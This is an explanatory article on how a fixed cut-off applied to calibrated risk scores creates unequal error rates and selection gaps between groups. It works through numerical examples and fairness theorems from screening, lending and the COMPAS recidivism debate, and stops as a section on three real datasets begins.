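# How a fixed cut-off on calibrated scores creates group disparities

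## Scores, calibration and cut-offs

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers often estimate how likely something is for each person, and then have to make a yes-or-no decision. They usually do this with a cut-off, giving a yes to everyone at or above a fixed number and a no to everyone below it. Using a cut-off can produce mistakes that affect one group much more than another, even when the estimates are equally accurate for both.

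Lung cancer screening in England uses fixed cut-offs on predicted risk. Under NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025), people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked can have their risk assessed. Staff enter facts such as age, years of smoking and family history of cancer into two statistical models. One estimates the probability of lung cancer over the next six years, and the other over the next five. The programme offers a low-dose CT scan to anyone who reaches 1.51% on the first model or 2.5% on the second, unless something such as severe frailty rules the scan out. If two people are both below the cut-off on the second model, and the first model puts one at 1.6% and the other at 1.4%, only the person at 1.6% is offered a scan, though the two estimates differ by just two in a thousand.

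A rule like this treats any two people with the same estimate alike, but its results can differ greatly between groups. Young, Katki and colleagues (2025), in *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, applied a single cut-off to survey data representing 44 million Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. Their score was the number of days of life a person could expect to gain from screening, not a probability, and the cut-off was the 16.2 days that the American College of Chest Physicians recommends. They assumed that the model was accurate for everyone. The rule made 27% of African American, 20% of non-Hispanic White, 9% of Asian American and 7% of Hispanic American people eligible. It captured 60% of the life that screening could have gained among African Americans, but only 26% among Hispanic Americans.

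Young and colleagues acknowledge that the model is somewhat less accurate for Asian Americans, but they attribute the gaps mainly to predicted benefits being higher in some groups than in others. Applying the same rule to everyone would therefore still produce unequal mistakes across groups, even if the scores were equally trustworthy for all of them.

### The basic terms

A *score* is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a person will have an outcome an institution wants to predict, such as lung cancer within six years, a loan default or a new arrest. S is the score, Y is the outcome (1 if the person has it, 0 if not) and A is the person's group.

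*Calibration within groups* is the exact version of "equally trustworthy". It holds when, in every group, of the people with score s, a share s turn out to have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a.

A score can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 0.2, and 10 of the women and 30 of the men turn out to have the outcome. The share across all 200 people is 20%, which matches the score, but the score is twice the women's actual rate and a third below the men's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if the same score stands for different risks in two groups, the decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. Calibration within groups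 removes that incentive.

The condition concerns sets of people. A score of 0.2 describes everyone who shares it, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, warn against reading it as one individual's probability. They also show that ordinary methods can come close to meeting the condition without special effort, so scores like those in the puzzle are realistic. They trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and found its scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

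A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome, and its *selection rate* is the share who get a yes. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. The selection rate depends on both the group's scores and the *cut-off*, the score t at or above which the decision is yes.

### Four possible results

Once the outcome is known, every decision is a true positive, a false positive, a false negative or a true negative. Take 100 people, 50 with a score of 0.6 and 50 with a score of 0.2. The scores are calibrated, so 30 of the first 50 and 10 of the second 50 have the outcome. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore gives 30 true positives, 20 false positives, 10 false negatives and 40 true negatives.

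| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Decision: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is 40% and the selection rate is 50%. There are 20 wrong yeses (false positives) and 10 wrong noes (false negatives).

Each column gives one error rate. Of the 60 people without the outcome, 20 got a yes, so the *false positive rate* is one in three. Of the 40 people with the outcome, 10 got a no, so the *false negative rate* is one in four.

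The rows give two other measures. Of the 50 people who got a yes, 30 have the outcome, so the *positive predictive value* is 60%. Of the 50 who got a no, 10 have the outcome, so the *false omission rate* is 20%. These match the two scores, 0.6 and 0.2, because the scores are calibrated. If people on each side of the cut-off had many different scores, the positive predictive value would be the average score of those who got a yes, and the false omission rate would be the average score of those who got a no.

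The two readings are easy to confuse because the same mistakes appear in both. The 20 wrong yeses went to a third of the people without the outcome, but they make up 40% of all yeses. Someone without the outcome will care about the first figure, which is the chance that a person like them got a yes, while an official going through a list of yeses will care about the second.

A "positive" can be good or bad for the person scored. In hiring, a yes means a job, so the mistake that harms the applicant is a wrong no. When a lender scores people for the risk of default, a yes marks someone as risky and leads to a refusal, so the mistake that harms the applicant is a wrong yes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. A false positive can also occur when everyone has applied the cut-off correctly. The English programme offers scans to people who sit exactly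 at its cut-off of 1.51%, though a calibrated model implies that between 98 and 99 in every 100 of them will not develop lung cancer in the next six years.

### Why institutions use cut-offs

Institutions use cut-offs partly because many decisions have only two options. A court either holds a defendant before trial or releases them, and a bank either grants a loan or refuses it. In the screening programme, staff have to record whether each participant was eligible for a scan, and a clinician has to justify the exposure to radiation. A fixed cut-off also makes clinics in different towns more likely to treat similar people alike, which is one aim of a national protocol.

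Screening places are often limited too. Screening needs scanners, radiographers and radiologists, and a lower cut-off uses more of each. For the second of its two models, NHS England considered evidence for a 2% cut-off but chose 2.5%, because the evidence for 2% came only from modelling studies and the lower cut-off might have led to substantially more scans.

Benger and Ligett (2026) prove in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that, for a given selection rate, selecting the people with the highest scores gives the highest positive predictive value and the lowest false omission rate that any rule based on those scores can reach. This is a good reason to fill a fixed number of places from the highest score down. The cut-off is the score at which the places run out. If too few places remain for everyone with that score, a lottery among them decides who gets one.

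### The cut-off that costs least

When the number of places is not limited, the standard argument for a cut-off is based on the losses from wrong decisions. Let c_FP be the loss from a wrong yes and c_FN the loss from a wrong no, and assume for now that right decisions cause no loss. Let s be one person's score.

A yes will be wrong if the person does not have the outcome, which has probability 1 − s. Its expected cost is (1 − s) × c_FP. A no will be wrong if the person does have the outcome, so its expected cost is s × c_FN. A yes is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

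(1 − s) × c_FP ≤ s × c_FN.

Collecting the terms in s gives s ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). The cut-off that minimises expected cost is therefore

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the cut-off t is one half. The worse a wrong yes is relative to a wrong no, the higher t is.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by their probability of repaying. It loses 5 units on a loan that goes bad and forgoes 1 unit of profit when it turns away a good customer, so the cut-off is t = 5 / (5 + 1), or about 0.83. An applicant with a score of 0.80 is likely to repay, but the bank does better to refuse, because lending has an expected cost of 0.20 × 5 = 1.0, against 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 for refusing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which it can be rational to decline a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

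The 5-to-1 ratio comes from a widely used set of German credit data, whose cost table Elkan criticises. The table counts the lost profit from a refused customer as a cost of 1, but doesn't count the same profit as a gain when the bank earns it. Measured from the bank's position before the decision, refusing any applicant is worth 0, a repaid loan is worth +1 and a default −5. The cut-off is 0.83 on either version, because it depends only on the gap between the right and the wrong decision, but the error distorts total costs. Elkan compares a bank with one customer in each of the table's four cells to a bank with four borrowers who all repay. The second bank is 8 units better off, but the difference is only 6 under the faulty table.

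It is safest to read c_FP and c_FN as the *extra* cost of a wrong decision compared with the right one. This reading also covers cases where right decisions have benefits or costs of their own, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) works out in full. Its main example is detention before trial. Detaining anyone has a cost, and detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime also has the benefit of preventing it. If a court detains someone who would not offend, the extra cost is the cost of detention. If it releases someone who would, the extra cost is the benefit of preventing the crime minus the cost of detention. With these values, the formula gives a cut-off equal to the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the court should detain people whose risk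 is 50% or more.

Medicine applies the same logic at much lower cut-offs. According to the American Heart Association's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), cholesterol-lowering treatment is worth considering from a 3% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, because statin trials show more benefit than potential harm from that level upwards. The formula also works backwards, giving the ratio of harms that a cut-off implies. A cut-off of 1.51% for a lung scan minimises expected harm only if leaving out a person who will develop cancer is about 65 times as bad as scanning a person who will not. NHS England took the number from research on the risk model, not from any such ratio, but every cut-off implies some judgement of this kind, whether or not anyone has made it openly.

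The cholesterol guidance also shows that a cut-off means little without knowing which score it applies to. The newer risk equations give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the older ones, and a 3% cut-off with the newer equations selects about as many US adults as a 5% cut-off did with the older ones.

The derivation assumes that the score is accurate, that the costs are the same for everyone, and that the institution can say yes to everyone above the cut-off. It also leaves out effects on third parties. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss each of these complications and still regard a single cut-off as a natural place to start. The derivation never uses the person's group, so if the costs are the same for everyone, the best cut-off is too. This is the main intellectual support for applying one rule to everyone, but the derivation does not address how the resulting mistakes are divided between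 groups.

### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for whether a system treats groups equally. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort them into three families, which they call independence, separation and sufficiency. The 100 people in the table above can serve as one group, with a second group for comparison.

The first family of criteria, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. If half of the first group is selected, half of the second group should be too. The appeal is that every group gets a proportionate share of whatever the institution hands out. However, the test does not depend on outcomes. A company that hired from two groups at the same rate would pass it, even if it chose carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly would then perform worse and give their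 group a bad record.

The second family requires equal error rates. In the second group, too, one in three people without the outcome should get a yes, and one in four people with the outcome should get a no. This is *equalised odds*. It lets selection rates differ where outcomes differ, and it focuses on who is harmed by mistakes. Some versions require only one of the two rates to match. In hiring, for instance, the false negative rate matters most to qualified applicants, because each wrong no is a lost opportunity. All these criteria depend on the recorded outcome being a decent measure of what people deserve or need, but records often reflect past injustice.

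In the third family, a score or a decision must mean the same thing in every group. For scores this is calibration within groups, and for decisions it is *predictive parity*. In the first group, 60% of those with a yes and 20% of those with a no have the outcome, so predictive parity requires the same percentages in the second. Some authors use the term for equality among those with a yes alone, but Benger and Ligett also require it among those with a no.

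When base rates differ, a system can in general satisfy only one family at a time. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend, critics pointed to the second family and defenders to the third. Calibration and predictive parity both belong to the third family, but Benger and Ligett stress that a single cut-off generally breaks predictive parity even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in every group.

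## How one cut-off turns calibrated scores into unequal error rates

A single cut-off usually makes error rates unequal as well. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Everyone has a score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the scores are calibrated within each group.

| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: people | 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
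| with the outcome | 40 | 120 | 180 | 160 | 500 |
| without the outcome | 160 | 180 | 120 | 40 | 500 |
| Group B: people | 650 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| with the outcome | 130 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 300 |
| without the outcome | 520 | 150 | 20 | 10 | 700 |

The base rate is 50% in A and 30% in B. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone at 0.6 or 0.8 gets a yes. In A, 120 people at 0.6 and 40 at 0.8 get a yes but do not have the outcome, so there are 160 wrong yeses. Another 40 people at 0.2 and 120 at 0.4 get a no but have the outcome, so there are also 160 wrong noes. B has 20 + 10 = 30 wrong yeses and 130 + 100 = 230 wrong noes.

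| Cut-off 0.5 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 160 / 500 = 32% | 30 / 700 = 4.3% |
| False negative rate | 160 / 500 = 32% | 230 / 300 = 76.7% |

A person without the outcome is more than seven times as likely to get a yes in group A as in group B. A person with the outcome is more than twice as likely to get a no in group B as in group A.

The rule ignores group membership, and at any given score the error rate is the same in both groups. At 0.6, everyone gets a yes, and 40% of those yeses are wrong in each group. The groups differ only in how many people have each score. Among people without the outcome, 160 of 500 in A are above the cut-off and wrongly get a yes, compared with 30 of 700 in B.

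A gap like this can lead directly to unequal treatment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone above a cut-off. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If scoring above the cut-off added 12 months, people in A who would not reoffend would serve 3.3 months more on average than those in B. Among people who would reoffend, those in A would serve 5.4 months more on average, because a larger share of those in B would fall below the cut-off.

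### Base rate and spread

A and B have very different base rates, but error rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate. Suppose group C has 500 people with a score of 0.2 and 500 with a score of 0.8, while group D has 500 at 0.4 and 500 at 0.6. Because the scores are calibrated, both base rates are 50%. With a cut-off of 0.7, half of C and nobody in D gets a yes. In C, 100 of the 500 people without the outcome get a wrong yes and 100 of the 500 with it get a wrong no, so the false positive and false negative rates are both 20%. In D, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 100%.

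C and D differ in their *spread*, which is how far a group's scores lie from its base rate. Every score in C is 0.3 from the base rate, and every score in D is 0.1 from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that spread depends on how well the available facts predict the outcome. Most scores will be near 0 or 1 if the facts predict it well, and near the base rate if they predict it badly. A lender with ten years of credit history for one group and six months for another could easily end up with scores like C's and D's.

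Corbett-Davies and Goel also examined both causes in real data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 21% of the Black defendants and 12% of the White defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. The researchers trained a model to predict these arrests and set a cut-off of 25%. The model distinguished defendants with a new arrest from those without one about equally well in both groups. Given one of each, it gave the higher score to the defendant with the new arrest 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among White defendants. Black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate, so worse information about them cannot have been the reason.

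They then made the Black defendants' scores less informative by combining low-risk and high-risk people into sets and giving everyone in a set its average score. The scores moved towards the base rate of 21%, fewer reached the 25% cut-off, and the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for White defendants only once the scores were barely better than chance. At that point, in a pair of people with different outcomes, the scores ranked the right person higher 57% of the time. A group's false positive rate can therefore be lower because the institution has less information about its members.

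Groups A and B differ in both base rate and spread. The average distance of scores from the group's base rate is 0.18 in A and 0.13 in B. We can separate the two causes by moving every score in A down by 0.2, which gives a hypothetical version of B with A's spread. This version has 200 people at 0, 300 at 0.2, 300 at 0.4 and 200 at 0.6, with a base rate of 30%. At a cut-off of 0.5, only the 200 people at 0.6 get a yes, and 80 of them do not have the outcome.

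| Cut-off 0.5 | Group A | A's spread, B's base rate | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| False negative rate | 32% | 60% | 76.7% |

By this calculation, the base rate accounts for most of both gaps, and the spread of B's scores around its base rate accounts for the rest. But the split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the spread before the base rate would attribute 10 percentage points of the gap in false positive rates to spread, instead of 7.

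### Chouldechova's identity

The conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values follows from simple counting. Suppose a group of n people has base rate p, false positive rate FPR, false negative rate FNR, and positive predictive value PPV.

- The number of true positives is n × p × (1 − FNR).
- The number of false positives is n × (1 − p) × FPR.
- Among people who get a yes, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not, so the number of false positives is also the number of true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

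Setting the two expressions for false positives equal gives

n × (1 − p) × FPR = n × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by n × (1 − p) gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In group A, where the positive predictive value is 68%, the right-hand side is 1 × (0.32/0.68) × 0.68 = 0.32. In group B, where it is 70%, the right-hand side is (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.233 = 0.043. Both match the rates in the table. The identity holds for any yes-or-no rule that gives at least one correct yes, whether or not the rule uses a calibrated score.

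Suppose two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates. The middle factor is then the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) differs. The groups therefore cannot have both the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate, unless the rule produces no false positives, which makes the middle factor zero.

Chouldechova used this to explain the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be in the high-risk category. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that people in that category reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both statements were correct. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1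 − p), were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If the positive predictive values match, the false positive rate divided by the share of reoffenders flagged must also be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The identity can also be used to calculate the effect of removing one of the gaps. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, while keeping their positive predictive value equal to the 59% observed for White defendants, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that letting the predictive values differ may be preferable in some cases. In the invented example, if group B had A's error rates of 32%, its positive predictive value would be 48%, against 68% in A.

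Calibrated scores need not give equal predictive values, as Benger and Ligett stress, so the identity alone does not prove that calibrated scores lead to unequal error rates. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) concludes that a calibrated system will have equal positive predictive values. However, its own derivation, which uses Bayes' rule, shows that this also requires the scores above the cut-off to have the same distribution in both groups. These distributions differ between A and B, which is why their positive predictive values are 68% and 70%.

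The base rates may also change in response to the rule. For example, some people may become more reliable if a lender offers better terms to reliable borrowers. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when people respond in this way, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even between groups that face quite different costs. The arithmetic still applies, so the groups must end up with the same base rate unless the rule gives no wrong yeses.

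### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- *balance for the negative class*, which means that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- *balance for the positive class*, which means that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

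They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone without it. This is true however the scores are produced, including by a human judge.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate p, so

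(1 − p) × x + p × y = p.

On a graph of x against y, this is a straight line whose slope depends only on p. Every such line passes through x = 0, y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If both balance conditions hold, the two groups have the same x and y, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. Lines for different base rates cross only at perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the groups can share any point on them.

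*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) puts the same equation in terms of errors. It treats x as a generalised false positive rate and 1 − y as a generalised false negative rate. Rearranging the equation gives p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. Adding up how far each person with the outcome scores below 1 therefore gives the same total as adding up the scores of everyone without the outcome.

For groups A and B, the averages are as follows.

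| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People without the outcome | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| People with the outcome | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Both balance conditions fail. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting calibration and both balance conditions only if the groups' base rates are close or the predictions are close to perfect.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much imbalance there must be. They start with the score's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). They multiply it by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. If a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, this product equals a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the differences in average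 scores.

For A and B together, the mean squared error is 0.196. Group A makes up 62.5% of the people with the outcome and 41.7% of the people without it. Multiplying the mean squared error by the difference between those shares gives about 0.041. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so this whole amount has to appear as differences in average scores. A more accurate score would make the total smaller, and a perfect one would make it zero.

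For C and D the product is zero, because each group makes up half of the people with the outcome and half of the people without it. People with the outcome still have an average score of 0.68 in C and 0.52 in D, while people without it average 0.32 in C and 0.48 in D. The differences are +0.16 and −0.16, which cancel in the sum. Equal base rates make balance possible, for example by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but do not guarantee it.

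### Why the result for scores does not settle decisions

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues compares average scores, while Chouldechova's identity compares the results of yes-or-no decisions. The theorem also covers decisions if each decision is treated as a score equal to the share of its recipients who have the outcome. Calibration within groups then becomes predictive parity, and the two balance conditions become equalised odds. But this version requires the decisions to be calibrated, not the original scores.

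Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that neither result rules out calibrated scores that lead to decisions with equal error rates across groups. For example, a group of 900 people might include 360 with a score of 2/3 and 540 with a score of 1/9. If the scores are calibrated, 240 of the first set and 60 of the second have the outcome, so the base rate is one third. With a cut-off of 0.5, 120 of the 600 people without the outcome get a wrong yes, and 60 of the 300 people with it get a wrong no. Both error rates are 20%, the same as in group C, even though C's base rate is 50%. Chouldechova's identity still holds because the positive predictive values differ, at 80% in C and 67% in the other group.

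Calibrated scores rarely produce equal error rates by accident. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar show when scores that do so can be constructed. In every group, the share of people with the outcome must be at or above the cut-off among those who get a yes, and below it among those who get a no. The available data must also predict the outcome well enough for both groups to reach the same pair of error rates. The researchers built such scores from the COMPAS data, removing the error-rate gaps while keeping calibration. However, they note that equalizing error rates generally means departing from the decisions that make the best use of the data.

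When base rates differ, calibrated scores and a single cut-off normally produce unequal error rates, but it is sometimes possible to equalize them by accepting lower accuracy. The two theorems rule out equal error rates together with predictive parity, and balanced average scores together with calibration. Neither shows that different base rates make equal error rates impossible under a single cut-off.

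### When the direction of the gap is predictable

In the main example, A has the higher base rate and the higher false positive rate, while B has the higher false negative rate. This holds at any cut-off that separates the scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation with base rates of 50% and 30%. Chouldechova writes only that the pattern will "generally" hold when predictive values are equal.

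The group with the lower base rate sometimes has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. Suppose one group has half its members at 0.2 and half at 0.6, and another has half at 0.4 and half at 0.8. Their base rates are 40% and 60%. The second group's scores have the same spread as the first's but are all 0.2 higher. With a cut-off of 0.5, the false positive rate is 33% in the first group and 25% in the second, and the false negative rates are 25% and 33%. Raising every score by the same amount therefore does not guarantee the direction of either gap.

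Camp (2025) proves in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that two assumptions together are enough. One is a weak form of calibration. People with the same score must have the outcome equally often in both groups, and a higher score must mean a higher rate. The score need not equal that rate, so scales such as the COMPAS scores of 1 to 10 are allowed.

The other assumption is the *monotone likelihood ratio* condition. The likelihood ratio at each score is the share of one group's members who have that score divided by the share of the other group's members who have it. The condition holds if this ratio never falls as the score rises.

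If both assumptions hold and the base rates differ, then at any cut-off that leaves people on both sides, the group with the higher base rate has

- a higher selection rate;
- a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate;
- a positive predictive value and a false omission rate at least as high as the other group's.

With calibrated scores, a share 1 − s of the people at score s do not have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Looking only at people without the outcome therefore multiplies the ratio by the same constant at every score, and the ratio still rises. So among people without the outcome, a larger share score above any cut-off in the group with the higher base rate. The same reasoning applies to people with the outcome, using s in place of 1 − s. A larger share of them get a yes in the group with the higher base rate, so a smaller share get a wrong no.

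Camp also gives a minimum size for the gap. The ratio of the false negative rates must be at least as large as the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the false positive rates must be at least as large as the ratio of the shares without the outcome, or both. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, this means that the false negative rate for White defendants must be at least 1.3 times the rate for Black defendants, or the false positive rate for Black defendants must be at least 1.2 times the rate for White defendants, or both. Camp found that the COMPAS scores met the condition, and that both minimums held at the cut-off ProPublica used.

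Anyone with a model's scores can check the condition by comparing the two groups' distributions. Camp cites evidence that it also holds in data on lending, police searches and law school admissions. It does not hold in the main example, where the ratio of A's share to B's is 0.31 at a score of 0.2, then 1.2, 6 and finally 4. Because the ratio falls at the end, Camp's theorem does not apply. The error rates still differ in the usual direction, but the positive predictive value is slightly higher in B, which the theorem would rule out if it applied.

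The theorem also does not apply to groups C and D, which have equal base rates but different score distributions. When base rates are equal, both assumptions can hold only if the score distributions are identical. Which of the two groups has the higher false positive rate depends on the cut-off. At 0.7 the rate is 20% in C and zero in D, but at 0.5 it is 20% in C and 40% in D.

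## The group difference added by rounding probabilities to yes or no

A cut-off rounds every score to 0 or 1, which can change the size of the difference between groups. In the main example, the average score is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, a difference of 20 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.5, half of A and a tenth of B get a yes, so the selection rates differ by 40 points.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, split the difference between groups' outcomes into a part that is already in the scores and a part that rounding adds. In their opening example, a company is about to automate its hiring. Its human recruiters hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men. The company knows only each applicant's gender, so the best score it can produce is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. These scores are calibrated within both groups. The company then applies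 a cut-off of one half, which minimises the number of wrong predictions, and hires every man and no women, so the difference in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

### The margin complement

A person's *margin complement* is their decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus their score. It shows how far rounding has moved them, and in which direction. With score S and cut-off t, the margin complement M is

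M = 1 − S if S ≥ t, and M = −S if S < t.

In the hiring case it is +0.49 for every man and −0.49 for every woman.

By definition, each person's decision equals S + M. Averaging over a group gives

selection rate = average score + average margin complement,

and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = gap in average scores + gap in average margin complements.

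In the hiring case, the difference of 100 percentage points between the groups consists of a 2-point difference in average scores and 98 points added by rounding. If the scores are calibrated within groups, the difference in average scores equals the difference in base rates.

The main example has a gap of 20 points in the scores, and the cut-off determines what rounding does to it.

| Cut-off | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Gap | Already in the scores | Added by rounding |
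|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 35% | 45 points | 20 | +25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 20 | +20 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 20 | −5 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, rounding raises as many scores as it lowers in group A, and by the same amounts, so the average margin complement is zero. In group B, it lowers 900 scores and raises 100, so the average margin complement is −0.20. With a cut-off of 0.7, rounding lowers the average score by 0.30 in A and 0.25 in B, so the gap between the groups shrinks.

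In terms of the errors in the previous section, a group's average margin complement with calibrated scores is its wrong yeses minus its wrong noes, divided by its size. At a cut-off of 0.5, A has 160 of each, so its average is 0. B has 30 wrong yeses and 230 wrong noes per 1,000 people, so its average is −0.20. Rounding therefore adds to the gap in selection rates when wrong yeses outnumber wrong noes by more in one group than in the other.

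Plecko and Bareinboim call an increase in the gap "bias amplification" and a decrease "bias amelioration". These labels depend on measuring the gap by subtraction. The base rate in A is 1.7 times the rate in B, but with a cut-off of 0.7 the selection rate in A is four times the rate in B, so the disparity measured as a ratio more than doubles.

### Direct, indirect and confounded paths

The simple split does not explain how group membership comes to be linked with the decision. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore add a causal diagram with three paths:

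- the *direct* path, from the group straight to the outcome;
- the *indirect* path, through things that group membership influences, such as education;
- the *confounded* path, which they call spurious, through background facts such as age that are associated with the group but not caused by it.

To separate the paths, they go from one group's average to the other's in steps. With women and men, the four averages are:

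1. the women's actual average;
2. the average the same women would have if they were men but kept their own education;
3. the average they would have if they were men and had the education they would then have got;
4. the men's actual average.

The change from 1 to 2 is the direct effect, from 2 to 3 the indirect effect, and from 3 to 4 the confounded effect. These three effects add up to the whole difference. In each hypothetical case, a person's decision equals their score plus their margin complement, so each effect splits into a score part and a rounding part.

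Suppose half of female applicants and 70% of male applicants have a PhD. A woman without a PhD has a 10% chance of being hired. Having a PhD adds 50 percentage points to anyone's chance, and being a man adds 10. The scores are then 0.1 for women without a PhD and 0.6 for women with one, and 0.2 for men without a PhD and 0.7 for men with one. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone with a PhD gets a job and nobody else does.

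| Path | Gap in scores | Added by rounding | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 points | −10 | 0 |
| Indirect, through the PhD | 10 points | +10 | 20 points |
| Total | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |

Rounding has removed the direct effect of gender and doubled the effect that runs through the PhD, which leaves the total unchanged.

Plecko and Bareinboim use the same kind of example but conclude that rounding enlarges both effects. For these numbers, their formula gives a total gap of 40 points. This would be correct if the qualification varied continuously, but they describe it as a degree that people either have or lack.

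### What the best score inherits from the outcome

Plecko and Bareinboim also prove that the best possible score has the same direct, indirect and confounded effects as the outcome. The best possible score is the true probability of the outcome given everything in the diagram: the group, the background facts and the facts that group membership influences. If the theorem applies, the group differences in the score already exist in the world, and only the margin complement is new.

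The best score for each combination of these facts is the average outcome of the people who have that combination. If no hidden factor affects both the facts and the outcome, setting the facts by intervention would give the same average. Each of the four averages above gives each combination the same weight for the score as for the outcome, so the average score equals the average outcome in all four.

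The proof requires the diagram to be right, with no unrecorded common causes except those that link the group to the background facts. It also requires the score to make full use of the recorded facts, a stronger condition than calibration within groups. In the PhD example, a company that ignored degrees could give every woman 0.35 and every man 0.55. Those scores are calibrated within both groups, and the total difference is still 20 points. But the direct path now accounts for all 20 points of the difference in scores and only 10 points of the difference in outcomes.

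For imperfect scores like these, Plecko and Bareinboim add a third part to the effect along each path, equal to the difference between the actual score's effect and the best score's effect. Here, this part is +10 points on the direct path and −10 on the indirect path. They also show that using a different cut-off for each group adds to the direct effect but does not change the effects along the other two paths.

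### Weak and strong business necessity

US employment law sometimes allows an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that this defence should specify whether it covers only differences in the scores or also those that rounding adds. They distinguish three cases for each path:

- If business necessity does not cover the path, neither the scores nor the margin complements may differ between groups along it.
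- Under *weak business necessity*, the scores must differ along the path by as much as the outcomes do, and rounding must add nothing.
- Under *strong business necessity*, the scores must again match the outcomes, but rounding may add or remove any amount.

Their audit algorithm takes the data, the scores, the decisions, the causal diagram and the case chosen for each path. It estimates the group's effect on the outcome, score, margin complement and decision along each path, then checks the relevant conditions. A system passes only if all three paths pass.

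The printed algorithm appears to contain a misprint. Its check for strong business necessity compares the score's effect with the effect on the decision, but the definition compares it with the effect on the outcome. Taken literally, the printed check would pass only if rounding added nothing to the group difference, and strong necessity would be no more permissive than weak necessity.

In the PhD example, suppose the employer can justify using the PhD but not gender. The indirect path passes under strong necessity but fails under weak necessity, because rounding adds 10 points. The direct path fails under both, because gender affects the scores by 10 points and the margin complements by −10, and both effects must be zero to pass. However, no applicant's decision depends directly on gender, so an auditor who cared only about decisions would not object to this path.

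### Intensive care, COMPAS and the census

Plecko and Bareinboim apply the method to three real datasets, using invented scenarios about how an institution might act on the scores.

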